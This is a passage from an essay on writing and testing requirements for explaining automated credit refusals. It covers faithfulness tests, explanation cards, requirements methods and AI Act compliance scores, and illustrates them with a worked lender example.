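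Feng and colleagues acknowledge that visible reasoning is useful only if it is faithful. A log of actions doesn't depend on the model's faithfulness if the software records them independently of the model's text. If the log shows that the agent opened the manager's email about restaurants, the officer has something to investigate, even if the agent never mentions the email in its reasoning. But these features serve the person using the agent, and the applicant would see none of them unless another rule gave him access.

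### Does conversation solve the problem?

Supporters of language models can reply that earlier methods didn't answer the questions people had. A chart ranks the factors in a refusal, but an applicant may want to know why he was refused when his brother was accepted, or whether $60,000 would have been enough. In a conversation, he can ask these questions and follow up until he understands.

In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) built a program that schedules nurses' shifts and answers questions about the schedule. If someone asks why a nurse called Zelda works days, the program works out what would happen if she did not. It might find that the alternative goes against her stated preference or leaves a shift short of staff, and it then gives that consequence, in plain language, as the reason.

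The program's sentences report a result it has computed. A chatbot that answers the same question from its general knowledge produces another self-written explanation, with the same doubts about whether it is true. Asking more questions does not remove those doubts. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who could question a language model were the worst at rejecting its wrong advice, even though it had access to computed explanations. Fluent text may also discourage people from asking further questions. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, an explanation cut the share of people with a follow-up question from 65% to 28%, even when the answer was wrong.

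Conversation is most useful when each question leads to a new calculation. If our applicant asks whether $60,000 would have been enough, the chatbot should put that figure into the lender's formula. The result is 12 − 7 + 3 = 8, still two points short, so the chatbot can tell him the lender would have refused him at that income too.

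## How can an explanation requirement be written and tested as a whole?

A lender whose chatbot can rerun the formula still has to decide which questions its explanations must answer and how to check whether they do. Suppose its only guidance is a company policy that "the applicant must receive a meaningful explanation". An engineer could respond with a SHAP chart, a designer with a friendly paragraph and a lawyer with a list of approved reasons, and nobody could show that any of them had broken the policy.

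Vagueness at this stage is hard to remove later. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, asked eight practitioners at the lorry maker Daimler Truck to collect, write down and check explanation requirements for a driver-assistance feature. The participants disagreed about what an explanation was, and then struggled to write measurable requirements. When checking the requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether the explanations would help anyone. They also had no legal expert to consult. These are early results from one company, but they suggest that teams should settle the main choices before building anything.

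### From one sentence to a requirement

Our refused applicant, whose file shows one year of credit history, can serve as the test case.

The lender should first settle who will read the explanation and why, because its other choices depend on this. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a European research centre on regulation, proposes a grid of four audiences and five purposes. The audiences are data scientists, the people who operate a system, the people it affects, and regulators or judges. The purposes include controlling a system's performance and contesting a decision. Our lender picks the affected person as its audience and contesting the decision as the purpose. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) describes such readers as knowing little about either the field or the technology, so the letter cannot assume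 that its reader knows what "utilisation" means.

"Contestation" is still too broad a purpose, because an applicant might dispute either his data or the rule. The lender narrows it to finding mistakes in the data. The letter must therefore answer the question "Which facts about me did you use, and which counted most against me?"

The purpose also helps decide the baseline. A comparison with narrowly approved applicants would leave our applicant's credit history out of the reasons. If he really has three years of history, he would not see the entry he needs to correct. A comparison with the average applicant puts history first among the reasons, so the lender chooses this baseline. Because the model has only three inputs, the lender also decides to print all the figures it recorded.

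The letter might read: "Your application scored 4 points, and we require 10 to lend. We recorded an income of $40,000, 70% of your credit limit in use and one year of credit history. Compared with our average applicant, you lost the most points for your short credit history. If any of these figures is wrong, you can send us proof within 30 days and a member of staff will review our decision."

### Choosing a check of faithfulness

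For this formula, an engineer can check the letter by hand.

For a complex model, the lender has to choose among tests that can give conflicting results. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine three common tests and show that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One, sufficiency, keeps only the facts the explanation names and measures how close the output stays to the original. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those facts and measures how far the output moves.

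A small example shows how they can conflict. Suppose a model adds 6 points if an applicant has both a high income and a long history, and deducts 2 points for high credit use. The average applicant gets the 6 points and no deduction. Our applicant has a low income, a short history and high credit use, so he is 8 points behind. One draft letter lists only his income as the reason, and another lists only his credit use.

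| Test | Letter naming income | Letter naming credit use | Better letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: give the average applicant only the named fact | Loses 6 of the 8 points | Loses 2 of the 8 points | Income |
| Comprehensiveness: replace the named fact in our applicant's file with the average | Regains nothing, because his history is still short | Regains 2 points | Credit use |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" leaves open which comparisons to make, which results count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine them. Whoever picks a test has to justify these choices from the setting. They applied this to a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons in refusal notices, and found that the setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others unresolved.

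Our lender invites applicants to correct their figures, so it needs to know whether a correction would change the score, which favours comprehensiveness. But correcting income and history together would regain 6 points that neither correction regains alone, so the lender should also test facts in pairs.

### Testing the letter on readers

Readers can draw unsupported conclusions from an accurate letter. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a decision on a credit card limit. The participants generally understood what each explanation showed, but when asked for something it did not show, they often invented a plausible answer without noticing that the information was missing.

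The lender's test should therefore cover what the letter leaves out as well as what it contains. The lender could recruit 200 people who resemble its applicants and give each of them a fictional borrower's papers and a refusal letter. In half the cases, one figure in the letter would contradict the papers. Readers would decide whether there was anything to dispute and what proof to send. They would also be asked whether an income of $50,000 would have been enough, and the correct answer would be that they can't know from the letter. Another 200 people would do the same with the lender's old letter, to show whether the new one is an improvement.

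The lender also needs a pass mark. For example, it might require that at least 80 of the 100 readers with a planted mistake find it, and that no more than 10 of the other 100 report one. These numbers are invented, and the lender would have to set its own by weighing the harm of each failure. Someone may lose a loan because of a missed mistake, while a false alarm takes up a few minutes of staff time, so the lender might tolerate more false alarms. It also has to say whether the mark applies to the sample or to applicants in general. If 80 of 100 readers succeed, the rate among applicants in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

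CERRE notes that four or five users are sometimes enough to judge an explanation reasonably well, while other cases need dozens or hundreds. The lender could show early drafts to a few people and save the large test for the final version. CERRE also advises regulators to take such tests into account instead of imagining themselves in the reader's place, since a letter that is clear to an official may be unclear to most applicants.

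Finally, the requirement should name who is responsible for each kind of failure. If a supplier built the model, it could be responsible for the Shapley values and the faithfulness check, while the lender is responsible for the recorded data, the wording and the reader test. The applicant has dealt only with the lender, so the lender should be responsible to him for all of these and settle with the supplier under their contract.

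### What happens when one choice changes

If the lender decides that the letter should help applicants get a loan next time, almost everything else in the requirement has to change.

| Choice | To find a mistake | To get a loan next time |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which facts did you use, and which counted most against me? | What could I change, and how long will the advice hold? |
| Method | Shapley values | Counterfactuals that cover a range |
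| Comparison | The average applicant | A measure of how hard each change would be |
| Wording | All recorded figures, the main reason and where to send proof | One or more routes, with conditions and an expiry date |
| Faithfulness check | Replace the named facts, singly and in pairs, and rerun the model | Rerun the model across the whole stated range |
| Reader test | Find a planted mistake | Predict which of several later applications would succeed |
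| Pass mark (invented illustration) | 80% find the mistake and at most 10% report one that isn't there | 80% of predictions are right |
| Who answers | Lender for data, wording and review; supplier for the calculation | The same, plus whoever retrains the model before the advice expires |

Other changes would affect more than one part of the requirement. If the reader were the loan officer, the lender would have to test whether she followed good recommendations and rejected bad ones. If the model had 200 inputs, the letter could not list every figure, so the choice of baseline would matter more because it would determine which figures the applicant saw.

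### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues have worked out much of the wording for advice on reapplying. Their sample explanation card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account with 100 marks in it. It adds that any larger amount would also be enough, provided the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. For our applicant, a card could state that an income of $70,000 or more is enough as long as his credit use does not rise above 70% and the lender does not change its formula.

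To make a card, the provider calculates the region in which the explanation holds and inserts the limits into a text template, which software can do automatically. A card cannot make an erratic model stable, but it can show the applicant that the advice is nearly useless, for example because it holds only for savings between 100 and 101 marks.

Günther and colleagues also designed a SHAP card for doctors. Its plot for age also shows the range of actual changes in the prediction. If the range is wide, the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age. The researchers concede that this card is more technical and hope someone will find a simpler version.

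Cards also make the provider responsible for stating which conclusions are safe, so readers do not need the expertise to work this out. The AI Act does not mention cards, but Günther and colleagues suggest that a provider could supply them to a bank under Article 13, and that the bank could use them to write the explanations it owes applicants under Article 86.

Nobody has yet tested whether the cards prevent misreadings. The closest evidence comes from Xuan and colleagues, who built a chatbot that detects when a question goes beyond the explanation on the screen. It tells the user why that explanation can't answer the question, then offers one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, the chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. In the earlier interviews, extra explanations from a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot had not reliably corrected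 such mistakes, which suggests that stating the limits matters. But a printed card cannot respond to an individual reader's misunderstanding. The chatbot also combined the limits with a second explanation, so the study does not show how much stating the limits would help on its own.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) warns that instructions for reading an explanation add a further layer of bias. A bank that writes its own cards could mention the limits that suit it and omit others. The provider's calculations therefore need checking as much as the explanation does.

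### Methods for writing requirements

*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) covers the whole process in three phases. First, legal or business experts list every explanation the organisation needs, with its audience, minimum content and a sample text. Engineers then build software that records which data, people and systems contributed to each decision and turns this record into sentences. Finally, stakeholders judge the resulting explanations.

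One of its sample requirements concerns a refused credit card. Its text says that an automated system considered the application and a credit score from an agency. This is true of every applicant, so it would not help our applicant find a mistake. Other sentences are more useful because the software can identify and link to the salary record and the late payment that affected a score. A record of these sources would suit our lender's purpose well, because a SHAP value cannot show where a figure came from.

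The engineers needed about two hours per sentence for a system that explains school places and 6.5 hours for the credit card system, where the figure includes time spent building the software. These figures leave out the legal analysis, the link to a real decision system and the validation of the explanations. The engineers were among the researchers who developed the method. Huynh and colleagues report very positive feedback from 12 people, but all of them came from the credit agency or a school admissions team, and none took part as an applicant.

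In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) address the narrower task of phrasing a requirement once someone has identified the need for an explanation. They collected desirable properties from the literature and from interviews with three developers, and asked 20 practitioners to rate them. The resulting guideline has ten properties: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness. Each comes with a writing instruction. The one for verifiability is to specify measurable criteria and avoid words such as "user-friendly".

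Our one-sentence policy fails several of these, since "meaningful" is ambiguous and nobody can verify it. Each requirement should also cover only one aspect, a property called singularity. A lender that wants to help applicants both find mistakes and reapply should therefore write two requirements and test them separately, even if one letter serves both.

Obaidi and colleagues left out two important properties, correctness and fit with the audience. They reasoned that nobody can judge these without knowing the readers and the context. A requirement could therefore have all ten properties and still specify the wrong explanation.

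They also built a tool that uses a language model to draft a requirement, check it against the guideline and suggest revisions. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, but everyone used the tool second, so practice may account for some of the gain. Eighteen developers then compared the handwritten requirements with those written using the tool and found no significant difference in quality. Participants also had the guideline when they wrote by hand, so the study cannot show whether the guideline improves requirements. One of the lowest-rated requirements written with the tool was for explanations to make a maths app easier to understand. It didn't specify which parts were confusing or how to check whether the explanations had worked.

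Plain-language explanations of legal requirements may help developers spot such gaps. In *From Regulation to Requirements*, practitioners identified concerns 40.0% of the time before reading these explanations and 59.2% of the time afterward.

### What a compliance score can show

A lender might hope to skip some of this work by choosing a method that experts rate as suitable for the law. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) scores ten methods against several articles of the AI Act. The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability and sparsity (how few factors an explanation contains). ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers revised all of them using the literature. A legal expert decided which properties each article requires, and the final score is an average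 that gives less weight to properties required only in part.

For Article 86, SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, which average to 0.80. Anchors, which explains a decision with a short if-then rule, comes second with 0.68. By the same formula, LIME gets 0.40, mainly because its results are unstable and easy to manipulate.

Such a score can help with a first selection. When an article requires an explanation of one decision, the framework excludes methods that describe only the whole model. Sovrano and colleagues state that the scores do not prove compliance.

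The scores also don't reflect most of the choices in our worked requirement. SHAP scores 0.80 with either baseline, although the two baselines produce different main reasons. The framework deliberately leaves out how an organisation presents an explanation, so a clear letter and an unreadable chart would score the same. It also leaves out what the reader wants to know. Dhar and colleagues start from the reader, matching SHAP to developers and auditors and recommending counterfactuals for the people a decision affects.

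The precise scores make the ranking look more certain than it is. Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and the order stayed the same, but they did not vary their own ratings of the methods. SHAP's lead depends on its top ratings for faithfulness, and researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness. If SHAP's two faithfulness ratings were 3 instead of 5, its total would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors.

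### The case for keeping the three sides apart

Coordinating engineers, designers and lawyers takes a lot of effort, and they have good reasons to work separately. A credit lawyer should not need to understand Shapley values, and an engineer can test faithfulness better than a panel of customers. Huynh and colleagues run their explanation software alongside the decision system, so different teams can maintain the two. If a new rule requires different wording, one team can rewrite the explanations without changing the decision system.

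Cost strengthens this argument, because a small lender that refuses 50 people a year cannot reasonably test every letter on 400 readers. A trade association could test a template once for many lenders if their models and customers were similar enough.

Separation also keeps the law stable while methods change. If the AI Act had prescribed SHAP, legislators might have had to amend it as researchers found the method's limits. CERRE recommends that regulators standardise the process for designing explanations and leave the technique open, much as EU law requires companies to assess risks to personal data without dictating the result. Standards bodies could add detail for particular uses, and courts would still decide whether an explanation was adequate. This part of the case succeeds because a statute can specify an explanation's reader and purpose and leave the baseline to people who can revise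 it more easily.

For some purposes, other measures work better than explanations. Audits can reveal discrimination, tests on past cases can measure accuracy, and a simpler model can make the faithfulness check trivial. An applicant who suspects a data error may only need to see his file. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that technical explanations alone do not give credit applicants knowledge they can act on, although companies often rely on nothing else to comply. The paper still holds that applicants should get a rationale. An audit cannot provide one, and a lender could pass every audit even if our applicant's file contained the wrong credit history.

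The case for separating the work fails where one specialist's choice limits what the next can do. Suppose an engineer, working alone, correctly compares our applicant with applicants who were only just approved and finds two reasons, income and credit use. A designer puts them into a clear sentence, and a lawyer confirms that US rules allow the comparison. All three have done their jobs, but the letter does not mention the credit history that the lender recorded wrongly.

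A lender can prevent this with much less than full joint design. Before anyone chooses a method, the three specialists need to agree on the reader, the purpose and the question. Engineers should give designers each result with its baseline and limits, and designers should ask before dropping either. Someone has to test the finished letter on readers, and repeat the test when the model or the wording changes substantially. If a supplier provides the explanations, under CERRE's approach it would document its choices as default settings, which the lender could test on its own customers and change.

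Some revision is still likely. Huynh and colleagues divided their engineering work into clearly separate tasks, but counted 13 times when a problem in one task forced changes in another. Sometimes a sentence in an explanation needed data that the system had never recorded. Our lender would probably discover its missing credit history in the same way, when test readers given a planted mistake in that entry found nothing in the letter to dispute.
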